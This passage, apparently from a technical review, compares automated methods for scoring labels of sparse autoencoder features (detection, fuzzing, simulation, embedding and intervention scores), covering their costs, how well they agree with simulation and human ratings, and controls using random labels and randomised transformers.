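| Simulation, one pass | \$36,000 | \$21,000 | \$75,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | \$187,000 | \$109,000 | \$391,000 |

The choice of provider now affects the cost more than two years of price changes. TokenCalc lists a cheaper version from DeepInfra, at \$0.13 for input and \$0.39 for output, which would reduce the cost of detection to \$2,300. Bedrock halves its price for batch jobs, which suit these tests because they don't need immediate answers. Researchers with their own hardware could pay less. SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B · Performance per Dollar* puts the hardware cost on Nvidia's B200 chips at \$0.07 to \$0.14 per million tokens, or roughly \$1,300 to \$2,400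 for detection on a million features.

Closed models remain much more expensive. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price page lists Claude Sonnet 5 at a standard rate of \$3 for input and \$15 for output, the same rate that the paper's costs imply for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Detection with Anthropic's mid-range model therefore still costs about \$55,000 per million features, although the model has improved. With GPT-6.2 Astra, which Willison (2026) lists at \$8 and \$40, it would cost about \$146,000.

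### Where the savings come from

Every prompt begins with instructions and worked examples that are the same for all features. Dividing the paper's token counts by 100 gives the number of these shared tokens each test uses per context.

| Test | Shared input tokens per context | Other input tokens per context | Output tokens per context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 119 | 51 | 2.4 |
| Fuzzing | 142 | 54 | 2.5 |
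| Simulation, one pass | 875 | 174 | 0.05 |
| Simulation, token by token | 4,510 | 459 | 467 |

Detection and fuzzing save most by putting five contexts in each prompt. If the shared text has $S$ tokens, each context adds $u$ tokens, and a prompt holds $k$ contexts, the input per context is

$$\frac{S}{k}+u$$

For detection, $S$ is 595 and $u$ is 51, so five contexts per prompt require 170 input tokens per context. One context per prompt would require 646, nearly four times as many, and detection would lose most of its advantage over one-pass simulation. Ten contexts per prompt would reduce the input to 111 tokens per context, although the judge might make more mistakes with a longer list.

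Some providers charge less for cached text, which is text they have recently processed and stored. Paulo and colleagues marked which tokens could qualify for this discount but left it out of their costs. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Willison gives a cached price of \$0.40, a twentieth of the normal input price. If OpenAI applied that price to prompts as short as 850 tokens, the cost of detection on a million features would fall from \$146,000 to about \$55,000. Caching reduces the cost of simulation even more, because more of its input is shared. If the shared text were free, one-pass simulation would use 3.4 times as many paid input tokens as detection, compared with 6.2 times without caching.

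Short answers matter most with models whose output tokens cost more. A list of five digits takes about 12 tokens, so output makes up less than 2 per cent of the cost of detection with Llama. In token-by-token simulation, output makes up about 10 per cent of the cost with Llama and 32 per cent with Claude.

One-pass simulation generates almost no output, but it requires the judge's probabilities for tokens inside the prompt, which providers of the leading closed models withhold. Researchers who want a closed judge must therefore use the token-by-token version, which costs \$219,100 per 100,000 features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Detection uses only the judge's written answer, so any model can serve as the judge.

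Even with an open model, reading the probabilities can be awkward. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, ran one-pass simulation with Llama 3.1 8B. The program first requested the 20 most probable tokens at each position, and 21 of 100 trial sequences failed because at least one position had no digit among its 20 tokens. Requesting the top 100 fixed nearly all the failures. The full run of 11,590 sequences took just over two hours on one H200 GPU, which was mostly idle while a CPU processed the lists of probabilities.

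Detection is also faster than simulation. EleutherAI timed both on five contexts, using a compressed Llama 3 70b on one A6000 graphics card. Detection or fuzzing took 4.3 seconds. Simulation took 74 seconds, partly because slow software forced the simulator's answers into a valid format. At 4.3 seconds per prompt, one card would take 2.7 years to test a million features on 100 contexts each if it handled the prompts one at a time, but in practice researchers run many prompts at once.

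### Smaller and cheaper judges

A smaller judge reduces the cost further, but it also tends to lower the scores. With the smallest of Paulo and colleagues' three judges, the median fuzzing and simulation scores fell along with the detection score:

| Judge | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70b | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8b | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

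Switching from Llama 70b to Claude brings no gain for fuzzing or detection, but it raises simulation scores. Paulo and colleagues therefore argue that it is fair to compare detection or fuzzing with Llama to simulation with Claude. Simulation then costs 54 times as much as detection on their one-pass estimate for Claude, and about 370 times as much on the token-by-token estimate. This comparison favors detection and fuzzing, since Claude raises the median simulation score by only 0.04.

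A smaller judge's lower scores do no harm if it still ranks the labels in the same order, but there is little evidence on whether it does. EleutherAI found a correlation between judges of different sizes, but many pairs of labels can switch order even when the overall correlation is high. *From Input to Output* (2026) compared two judges on 250 features from autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, using two label scores other than detection. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed on whether a label passed in 87 per cent of cases for one score and 80 per cent for the other. Because both judges are large models and neither score is detection, these figures are only a rough guide to how a small detection judge would perform.

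If a smaller judge shrinks every label's margin over chance by the same proportion, using more contexts can make up for it. For fuzzing, the median margin falls from 0.26 with Llama 70b to 0.20 with Llama 8b. The 8b judge would then need about twice as many contexts to distinguish the same two labels, because the difference between their scores is smaller and each verdict is slightly noisier. For detection, it would need about 1.6 times as many. The 8b judge would be cheaper overall if it cost less than half as much per token. But more contexts can't correct a judge that consistently misinterprets one kind of label, such as labels about grammar.

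Fuzzing scores can change with the judge. For 500 GPT-2 features, Chen reports an average of 0.864 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.812 with Llama 3.1 70b. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) used an 8b judge to score labels for one autoencoder and a 70b judge for another, so any difference between the two sets of detection scores could come partly from the judges.

A specialised model may be cheaper than a small general one. Chen tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Jev costs \$0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output, so detection on 100 contexts costs \$58 per 100,000 features. Chen compares this with an estimate of \$588 for Llama, which is ten times as much, but Llama at \$0.20 per million tokens would cost only about six times as much. On 50 GPT-2 features, Jev's fuzzing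 score averaged 0.797, close to the 0.790 for Llama 3.1 70b. This is weak evidence that the two are equally good, because many of the answers can be guessed from how the test items were constructed.

### How many features researchers test

Paulo and colleagues wrote labels for millions of features. They and Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, released labels for several sets of autoencoders, the largest with 262,000 features each. Their published comparisons of scores cover far fewer features. They used just over 500 to test the choice of explainer and examples, about 300 in each layer to test the effect of depth, and only 100 for simulation with Claude because of its cost.

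A well-funded group could afford to score every feature. Autoencoders with 131,000 features at each of the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9b have 5.5 million features in total. Running detection on 100 contexts per feature would cost about \$32,000 at 2024 prices and \$19,000 at \$0.20 per million tokens. Chen projects that scoring 426,000 features of Gemma 2 2B with Jev would cost \$32 and take 17 hours. That projection uses 640 tokens of text per feature, compared with the 3,200 in 100 contexts.

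Few public labels seem to have a stored score. In September 2026, Chen found only one autoencoder on Neuronpedia with fuzzing runs at scale, for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Chen drew 500 of its features at random. Those 500 had 1,001 runs in total, nearly all from early 2025, with 25 contexts per run. Among the first 1,200 features of an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, only 12 had any stored run.

Studies that compare autoencoder designs usually test a small sample of features. *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) trained single autoencoders on groups of neighbouring layers and scored 64 random features from each. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) compared autoencoders trained on medical text with general ones, and tested only 1,000 features "to limit the computational load". SAEBench also uses 1,000.

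The judge's fees can hardly explain such small samples. At 2024 prices, detection on 100 contexts per feature costs 38 cents for 64 features and \$5.88 for 1,000. If scores vary as widely across features as they did for Paulo and colleagues, increasing the sample from 64 to 1,000 features per autoencoder cuts the standard error of the difference between two autoencoders' average detection scores from about 0.03 to 0.007. Ghilardi and colleagues reduced the error by averaging over a model's layers, but they couldn't have seen a small difference at any one layer. The money could also pay for more contexts per feature, since van der Ben and colleagues found that scores change from one draw of contexts to the next.

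Collecting the contexts may be the greater obstacle. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* relied on contexts that Neuronpedia had already collected and gave no detection scores for one autoencoder because no such contexts were public. O'Neill and colleagues processed 49 million tokens and considered only features with at least 250 examples.

Rare features are the hardest to test. Paulo and colleagues need 140 activating contexts per feature, 40 for the explainer and 100 for the judge. About 30 per cent of features fired no more than 200 times in their web sample, compared with 15 per cent on the Pile, a text collection closer to the autoencoder's training data. For a smaller autoencoder with 16,000 features, the share was about 10 per cent even on the web sample. Collecting 140 contexts for a feature that fires once in a million tokens would require running the model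 on about 140 million tokens, however cheap the judge is.

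## Agreement and disagreement with simulation scores and human ratings

Detection, fuzzing and embedding scores take much less compute than simulation, but this helps only if they rank labels well. Researchers have compared their rankings with simulation scores and human ratings. Fuzzing agrees most closely with both, detection less closely, and embedding only weakly.

### Correlations over 800 labels

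Paulo and colleagues used every method to score 800 labels for features from four layers of Gemma 2 9b. They tested each label on 100 activating and 100 non-activating contexts, then computed Spearman correlations between the scores. An earlier version of their paper reports the same comparison for 600 labels.

| Score | Correlation with simulation, 800 labels | Earlier version, 600 labels | Pairs of labels in the same order as simulation |
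|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.70 | 78% |
| Detection | 0.44 | 0.44 | 65% |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.33 | 59% |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.20 | 55% |

The last column converts the 800-label correlations into the chance that a score and simulation agree on which of two random labels is better, assuming that the scores are roughly normally distributed. Random guessing would agree with simulation 50 per cent of the time. Fuzzing would disagree with simulation on more than one pair in five, and detection on about one pair in three.

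The four scores rank in the same order in both versions of the paper. If the two sets of labels were independent samples, the rise for fuzzing would be about two standard errors and the falls for embedding and surprisal about one each, so the changes may be mostly noise.

The earlier version also shows how the scores correlate with one another:

| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
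|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Simulation | | | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

Across 800 labels, detection correlates at 0.73 with fuzzing and 0.71 with embedding. Fuzzing and simulation depend on individual tokens, while embedding and surprisal depend on the text as a whole. Detection also uses the whole text, but its judge can look for a particular word, which may be why it correlates with both groups.

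Detection seems to add nothing to fuzzing as a predictor of simulation. Write $r_{DS}$, $r_{FS}$ and $r_{FD}$ for the correlations of detection with simulation, fuzzing with simulation, and fuzzing with detection. The partial correlation between detection and simulation, which holds the fuzzing score fixed, is

$$\frac{r_{DS}-r_{FS}\,r_{FD}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{FS}^2)(1-r_{FD}^2)}}=\frac{0.44-0.75\times0.73}{\sqrt{(1-0.75^2)(1-0.73^2)}}\approx-0.24$$

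Among labels with the same fuzzing score, those with higher detection scores therefore tend to have slightly lower simulation scores. Averaging the two cheap scores also makes the agreement worse. If detection and fuzzing scores vary by about the same amount, the correlation of their average with simulation is

$$\frac{r_{FS}+r_{DS}}{\sqrt{2(1+r_{FD})}}=\frac{0.75+0.44}{\sqrt{2\times1.73}}\approx0.64$$

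which is lower than the 0.75 for fuzzing alone. In its July 2024 post, EleutherAI reported a Pearson correlation of 0.61 between this average and simulation. The two figures are close, but this could be a coincidence, because the features and the way of making wrong fuzzing items were different. The later correlation of 0.73 between detection and fuzzing is also a large change from the post, where they had none for one set of labels.

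A weak simulator could also lower the correlations, since its errors would add noise to the simulation scores. Paulo and colleagues reran simulation on 100 labels with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is better at the task than Llama 3.1 70b. With only 100 labels, a true correlation of 0.75 would usually produce a sample correlation between 0.65 and 0.82, so only a large effect of the simulator would be detectable.

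These correlations apply to one version of each test. Van der Ben and colleagues, for example, report detection as an AUROC. In their fuzzing test, they hide tokens in activating texts and ask the judge whether the original token would activate the feature. A score computed this way may correlate with simulation scores more or less strongly than Paulo and colleagues' score does.

### What simulation itself measures

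A low correlation with simulation scores is evidence against another scoring method only if the simulation scores are accurate. EleutherAI said it did not treat simulation as "ground-truth" and used the comparison as a sanity check. One reason is that simulation overrates labels that are too broad, so a better method should disagree with it about those labels.

Another reason is that a simulation score combines two abilities. The judge has to know which texts activate the feature strongly, and it has to find the active tokens within each text. Chen separates the two with a formula that can be written as

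$$r=r_w\sqrt{(1-\beta)(1-\hat\beta)}+r_b\sqrt{\beta\hat\beta}$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation between true and predicted activations within texts, and $r_b$ is the correlation between the texts' average levels. The quantity $\beta$ is the share of the variance in true activations that comes from differences between texts, and $\hat\beta$ is the same share for the predictions. If a judge predicts each text's average level correctly and gives every token in the text that value, $r_b$ and $\hat\beta$ are both 1. Its score is then $\sqrt{\beta}$, even though it hasn't identified which tokens are active.

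How high this score is depends on the feature. Suppose that half of the test texts activate the feature, which is on at a constant strength for a share $q$ of their tokens and off everywhere else. Then

$$\sqrt{\beta}=\sqrt{\frac{q}{2-q}}$$

This is 0.09 for a feature that fires on one token in 64 and 0.58 for a feature that fires on half of the tokens. The simulation score of a feature tied to single words therefore depends almost entirely on locating tokens, which fits the strong correlation with fuzzing. For a feature that stays on through long passages, recognising the right kind of text is enough for a high score, so two labels with a simulation score of 0.5 can have quite different strengths.

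### Ratings by people

Paulo and colleagues also compared the scores with human ratings, which covered 81 labels and 700 contexts. The table shows approximate 95 per cent intervals for a sample of 81.

| Score | Correlation with human ratings | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.56 to 0.79 |
| Simulation | 0.60 | 0.44 to 0.72 |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.43 to 0.72 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 0.13 to 0.52 |
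| Embedding | 0.32 | 0.11 to 0.50 |

Simulation correlates with the human ratings no better than detection does, although it costs several times as much. Fuzzing has the highest correlation, but its lead over simulation may be due to chance. If fuzzing and simulation scores correlate at 0.75 on these labels too, a gap of at least 0.09 in either direction would arise by chance about one time in eight. The gap between detection and embedding is much too large to be a likely result of chance. An average of fewer than nine contexts per label probably makes the ratings noisy, which lowers all five correlations.

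Detection and simulation scores correlate about equally well with human ratings but only at 0.44 with each other, so each probably measures something that the other misses. If the 0.44 correlation also holds for these labels, the best weighted combination of the two would correlate with the ratings at about 0.70. Fuzzing scores alone correlate with the ratings nearly as well.

In *C$^{2}$R* (2026), which proposes a way to train autoencoders, three people with high-school-level English did the judge's task for 30 features, making 450 predictions each. They agreed with GPT-5-mini on 97.3 per cent of the predictions, but the Pearson correlation between human and model scores for the features was only 0.74. These figures are compatible because each feature had only 15 predictions, so a single different answer can change its score by 0.07, which can lower the correlation if most features have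 similar scores. The high agreement suggests that the model applies labels much as people do, but it does not show whether the labels are good.

*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) tests labels for a model that retrieves medical texts. Five medical experts read 30 passages, half of which activated the feature being tested, and rated from 1 to 4 how likely each passage was to activate it. Their averaged ratings classified 27 passages correctly and had an AUROC of 0.92. All three errors were activating passages that the experts rated as unlikely to activate the feature, so these labels were more often too narrow than too broad. The 30 features came from the 60 with the highest automated scores, so the result suggests that high-scoring labels are usually usable but can't show whether low-scoring labels are worse.

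In *From Input to Output*, two people rated how plausible they found the descriptions of 40 features, chosen to include low, middle and high automated scores. One person's pass or fail decisions matched the automated ones for 38 features, and the other's for 37. This is only indirect support for detection or fuzzing, because the automated score rates a description of the feature's function, based on both its input and its effect on output. The two people also rated only plausibility, and a plausible description can still make poor predictions.

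### Four labels with contradictory scores

Paulo and colleagues describe four labels that do well on one test and badly on another.

| Subject of the label | High score | Low score | Likely strength | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A linking verb | Fuzzing 0.90 | Detection 0.43 | Names the right token | Leaves out the context |
| URLs | Fuzzing 0.97 | Simulation 0.19 | Names the right stretch of text | Doesn't say which part is active |
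| The word "plus" | Simulation 0.73 | Embedding 0.43 | Names the right token | Has no subject for an encoder to match |
| Words about movement | Embedding 0.74 | Simulation 0.04 | Names the right subject | Doesn't locate the active tokens |

A linking verb is a word such as "is" that joins a subject to its description. Linking verbs occur in most passages, so a label that names them helps little in detection but works well in fuzzing. This pattern suggests that the feature fires on only some linking verbs. A researcher could find out which ones by testing the label on hard negatives, which are passages where a linking verb occurs but the feature does not fire.

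A detection score of 0.43 on 200 contexts is only two standard errors below 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Some labels that contain no useful information about whole passages will score that low by chance.

With the URL label, the judge can recognise a marked link but can't predict which of its many tokens activate the feature. For a rare feature that is either on or off, the simulation score is about $\sqrt{\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}$. If the judge predicts activity on every token of every link, and so has a recall of 1, a score of 0.19 implies a precision of $0.19^2\approx0.036$, or about one active token in every 28 predicted. The label could still be useful for finding links, and adding a phrase such as "the slash after the domain name" might raise its simulation score considerably if the feature fired there.

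The low embedding score for "plus" is probably weak evidence about the label's quality. Texts on any subject can contain the word, so an encoder has little basis for ranking them. When a label has a high simulation score but a low embedding score, the cause is therefore usually a limitation of the encoder, and the label does not need correction.

The label about movement has the opposite problem. Passages that activate the feature are evidently closer in subject to the label than random text, but the judge's token-by-token predictions are almost unrelated to the true activations. The feature might fire on only a few words about movement, or on words next to them. A fuzzing test could help distinguish these cases. If the judge classifies the active tokens as words about movement, the label is too broad, and if it doesn't, the label names the wrong tokens.

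Such extreme disagreements are uncommon between fuzzing and detection. If their scores follow normal curves with a rank correlation of 0.73, only 1 to 2 per cent of the labels in the top quarter for fuzzing are in the bottom quarter for detection. For simulation and embedding, with a correlation of 0.28, the share is about 14 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for two unrelated scores. Discarding the bottom quarter of labels by embedding score would therefore remove about one in seven of the labels in the top quarter for simulation.

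### Comparing whole autoencoders

The scores agree better when researchers average them over many features. Paulo and colleagues give median scores for eight sets of features and neurons:

| Set | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8b, 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8b, 262,000 features from the MLP | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 2 9b, 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9b, 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
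| Gemma 2 9b, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9b, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8b, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8b, top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The MLP is the part of each layer that contains the neurons, and "top 32" means the team counted only the 32 most active neurons on each token. Fuzzing and detection rank the eight sets in the same order, apart from one tie, although their scores for individual labels often disagree. Averaging over a set removes much of the noise, and faults such as a missing context affect only some of the labels in each set. The differences between sets are also large here, which makes agreement easier.

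Simulation supports the same conclusion in a comparison of autoencoders with transcoders. An autoencoder reconstructs activations from themselves, whereas a transcoder uses a similar layer of sparse features to predict a component's output from its input. A skip transcoder adds a direct linear path from input to output. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders and skip transcoders on the MLPs of four models. Each cell below gives the autoencoder average, then the skip transcoder average.

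| Model | Active features per token | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32 | 0.746, 0.864 | 0.702, 0.809 | 0.28, 0.47 |
| Pythia 160M | 64 | 0.718, 0.869 | 0.672, 0.811 | 0.30, 0.42 |
| Pythia 410M | 32 | 0.784, 0.895 | 0.727, 0.838 | 0.35, 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 0.772, 0.857 | 0.717, 0.794 | 0.34, 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 0.805, 0.846 | 0.758, 0.796 | 0.35, 0.44 |

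The skip transcoder has higher average fuzzing, detection and simulation scores than the autoencoder in every row. The tests give conflicting results on whether allowing more active features per token makes the features harder to describe. When the number rises from 32 to 64 in Pythia 160M, the autoencoder's fuzzing and detection scores fall by about 0.03, while its simulation score rises by 0.02. For the skip transcoder, the fuzzing and detection scores rise slightly, while the simulation score falls by 0.05.

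This disagreement may be only noise, because the simulation averages come from 50 features and the others from 500. If simulation scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 across features, the standard error of the difference between two simulation averages is 0.05. The tests also covered different text. Detection and fuzzing used 50 activating and 50 non-activating contexts for each feature, while simulation used only the 50 activating ones, so simulation scores don't measure how well a label excludes other text.

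Simulation and fuzzing scores also broadly agree on Matryoshka autoencoders, which have nested groups of features and are trained to reconstruct well from the first group alone. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared such autoencoders with ordinary ones on Gemma 2 2B, with groups of about 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 features. The Matryoshka features had lower average simulation scores and did slightly worse on fuzzing, although they reconstructed the model's activity better from a limited number of features.

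Simulation and fuzzing scores both suggest that the earliest Matryoshka features are the easiest to describe. The average simulation score was 0.74 for the innermost group and 0.57 for the outermost group, which includes the inner ones. The first features scored above average on fuzzing, but scores soon dropped for later features. Peter and Søgaard suggest that training puts the most meaningful features first.

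Even the lower of these simulation averages is far above the 0.28 to 0.35 reported for autoencoders in the transcoder study, although both studies used Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. Peter and Søgaard used only ten test texts per feature and a different layer and mix of features. Simulation scores can therefore be used to rank autoencoders within a study, but comparing scores between studies is risky.

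### Labels written by people

If the scores measured quality as people see it, careful human labels should do well. Paulo and colleagues had people label 100 features and compared the median scores with those of machine-written labels:

| Who wrote the labels | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
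| Llama 3.1 70b | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8b | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |

Human labels score about the same as those from the larger models on fuzzing and detection but clearly higher on simulation, perhaps because people are better at describing exactly which tokens are active. The size of the difference is hard to judge because the published spread of the simulation scores looks wrong. The middle half of the scores for human labels is reported to lie between 0.32 and 0.39, which is very narrow for a score that ranged from 0.04 to 0.73 in the four cases above. The reported range may instead describe the uncertainty of the median.

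People did much worse in a 2026 test. Parkhamchuk and Payne asked experts in the field to label features of Gemma 2 2B. The experts could write their own test prompts and strengthen a feature to see how the model's output changed. Each label had to cover most of the feature's activations (including weak ones), define clear limits, mention effects on output, and fit into one or two sentences. The competing labels came from delphi and an AI agent with tools similar to the experts'. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the machine labels and judged all the labels.

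The post's summary gives 58 per cent for the experts, 82 per cent for the agent and 84 per cent for delphi, but these figures are not comparable. The 58 per cent is a detection score, while the other two are averages of detection, fuzzing and embedding. The full results cover 27 features:

| Labels from | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
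| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

Averaged over all three scores, the experts' labels are 16 points below delphi's, not 26. Nearly all of the gap comes from detection and fuzzing, the two tests that use a judge. On embedding, the experts' labels are less than two points behind, so they evidently describe the right subjects.

One example suggests that the judge caused much of the gap. Delphi's label for a feature, "The phrase 'so far'", had a detection score of 97.5 per cent. The expert's label, under which the feature fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far" and on "to" in "to date", scored 59 per cent. A judge that follows the expert's label should accept every passage that fits Delphi's and lose points only on non-activating passages with "thus far" or "to date", which are rare in random text. The wider coverage can't explain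 a fall of almost 40 points unless the test deliberately included such passages. The judge more likely misapplied the longer description.

Another expert label, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored 30.5 per cent on detection and 26.5 per cent on fuzzing, although it had seemed accurate in manual tests. An uninformative label would be very unlikely to score so far below 50 per cent. Reversing the judge's answers would have given 69.5 and 73.5 per cent, so the judge may have understood the label as nearly the opposite of what the expert meant.

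Parkhamchuk and Payne take the results as weak evidence that the features limit how high any label can score. The experts' low scores don't support this well, because if the features were the only limit, the experts' labels should have scored about as high as delphi's. The gap between the experts and delphi also doesn't grow with feature complexity. The experts scored 19.5 points below delphi on features that fire mostly on one token, and 16.7 points below on features whose activity is spread over the most tokens. The best scores by any method are better evidence of a limit, since they fall from 91.6 per cent on the first group to 76.7 per cent on the second.

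The sample is small, and the experts wrote for human readers, while the agent had access to its scores and could revise its labels to raise them. EleutherAI had already warned in 2024 that people don't always write labels to get high detection and fuzzing scores, and that labels people find good might need other tests. The result shows that choosing labels by these scores can mean rejecting careful descriptions in favour of short ones that are easy for a small judge model to apply. It doesn't show that experts understand features less well than delphi does.

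### Features described by their effect on output

Some disagreements arise because a label describes how a feature affects the model's next words, while detection, fuzzing and simulation all test how well a label describes the text where the feature fires. EleutherAI distinguishes input features, which respond to a pattern in the text, from output features, which make certain words more likely, though a feature can do both. In late layers of Pythia, EleutherAI found features whose activating text had no visible pattern but which promoted sets of related words.

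Parkhamchuk and Payne examined delphi's labels for 50 features and judged 19 of them to be faulty. In seven of these cases, the feature was easier to describe by its effect on output, but delphi had described only the input. Seven other labels did not match the feature's range of activations, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long.

A correct label for an output feature can score lower than an incomplete one. An expert's label for one feature, that it predicts the next token will relate to applications, had a detection score of 55 per cent, while Delphi's label, which described the input, scored 85.5 per cent. The expert's label may well be more useful to someone who wants to change the model's output, but it is harder for a judge to apply. The agent had a tool for discovering effects on output but rarely used it, because the findings didn't raise the scores.

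Paulo and colleagues proposed a separate test for these labels, the intervention score:

1. Take text from places where the feature fires and cut it off at the first active token.
2. Let the model continue the text by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature strengthened.
3. Give each continuation to a judge, Llama 3.1 8B, and measure how probable it finds the label as a description of what the passage contains an unusual amount of.
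4. Average the difference over 30 texts.

In symbols, let $x$ be a starting text, $i$ a continuation with the intervention, $g$ a normal one, and $z$ the label. The score is

$$S=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbb{E}_i\log p(z\mid i)-\mathbb{E}_g\log p(z\mid g)\big]$$

Suppose the label "numbers" has a log-probability of −9 after normal continuations and −5 after those with the feature strengthened. The score is 4, so the intervention made the label $e^4\approx55$ times as probable.

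A very strong intervention can make any feature look easy to describe, because the model may produce the same few words every time. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at a fixed strength. They measure strength by how much the intervention changes the model's next-token probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9b, many features with low fuzzing scores had high intervention scores. Intervention scores were higher in later layers. In early layers, they were low for nearly all features and correlated little with fuzzing scores. The correlation was also weak in layer 41, the last layer, for reasons Paulo and colleagues consider unclear.

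However, the two scores evaluate different labels. For the intervention test, a second explainer wrote a new label from the tokens that became more probable when the team strengthened the feature. A low fuzzing score and a high intervention score therefore mean that the first label describes the feature's input poorly, while the second describes its output well. A better explainer might still find a good description of the input. For someone who wants to steer a model with a feature, the output label is the one to check, because a high fuzzing score for the input label doesn't guarantee that strengthening the feature will have the expected effect.

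## Scores reached with random labels, random networks or no label

A fuzzing score of 0.76 means little unless worthless labels score much lower on the same test. Researchers have checked this by scoring random labels and the features of random networks. Chen also tried simple rules for answering the test items without a label, and some of these rules scored higher than the judges.

### Random labels and a random autoencoder

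Paulo and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, the judge tested real features with randomly assigned labels. In the second, the autoencoder had random weights, so each feature was an arbitrary direction in the model's activations. The table gives median scores, with interquartile ranges in brackets.

| Autoencoder and labels | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, random labels | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) |
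| Random weights | 0.55 (0.50–0.60) | 0.54 (0.50–0.59) |
| Trained, its own labels | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) |

The scores of random labels vary more than guessing would explain. With 200 independent guesses per feature, the middle half of scores would lie between about 0.48 and 0.52, but a quarter of random labels score 0.57 or higher on fuzzing. Some wrong labels may fit a feature by accident, or the judge may make similar errors throughout a prompt. A fuzzing score of 0.57 for a single feature is therefore weak evidence that its label is good.

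A random direction probably scores slightly above chance because it responds more to some words than to others, and a label can partly describe this pattern. Its margin over chance is about a fifth of the trained autoencoder's on fuzzing and a sixth on detection. Most of a typical score's margin over chance therefore depends on having a trained autoencoder and the right label.

### Features of an untrained network

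Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead and trained the autoencoder normally. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some versions had the weights from before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and either kept or replaced the embeddings, the vectors a model first assigns to its tokens.

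They also built a control that should have no describable features. It kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so the model's input did not show when a token was repeated.

The team labelled and scored 100 random features from each autoencoder, using Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and judge. In the largest model, the fuzzing AUROCs for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose label scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models. For two of the smaller models, the team also tried training the autoencoders on ten times as much text, which made little difference.

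Heap and colleagues also published scores for individual features from the largest model, two from each of eight layers. The next table shows their averages. "Spread" is the entropy of a feature's activation over different tokens, which is 0 if the feature fires on only one token.

| Version of the model | Score, layers 0–12 | Score, layers 16–28 | Spread, layers 0–12 | Spread, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
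| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Random weights and embeddings | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Each average covers only eight features, so score differences of less than about 0.1 could be chance. The trained and randomised models differ much more in the range of tokens their features respond to. Later features respond to a wider range in the trained model, but still respond to only one or a few tokens in the randomised versions.

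One feature from layer 24 of the fully randomised model fires on the word "vegetables". Its label names that word and scores 0.96, which is correct, because the label does predict where the feature fires. The mistake would be to conclude that the model has learned something about vegetables. Even a random model gives each token its own vector, and its layers can transform that vector without losing track of the token. If an activation vector is a sparse combination of directions, $x=Dz$, then multiplying it by a weight matrix $W$ gives

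$$Wx=(WD)z$$

The result is the same combination $z$ with new directions, which an autoencoder can often recover. Real layers are not purely linear, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random layers with ReLU also preserve this structure and may strengthen it.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence against fuzzing as a test of labels, but it does show that a high average score can't establish that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. Heap and colleagues add that trained models may still contain much that random ones lack. One feature in layer 16 of the trained model fires on many different numbers in addresses and similar text, and its label scores 0.957. No published feature from the randomised models both fires on such a wide range of tokens and has a label that scores so high.

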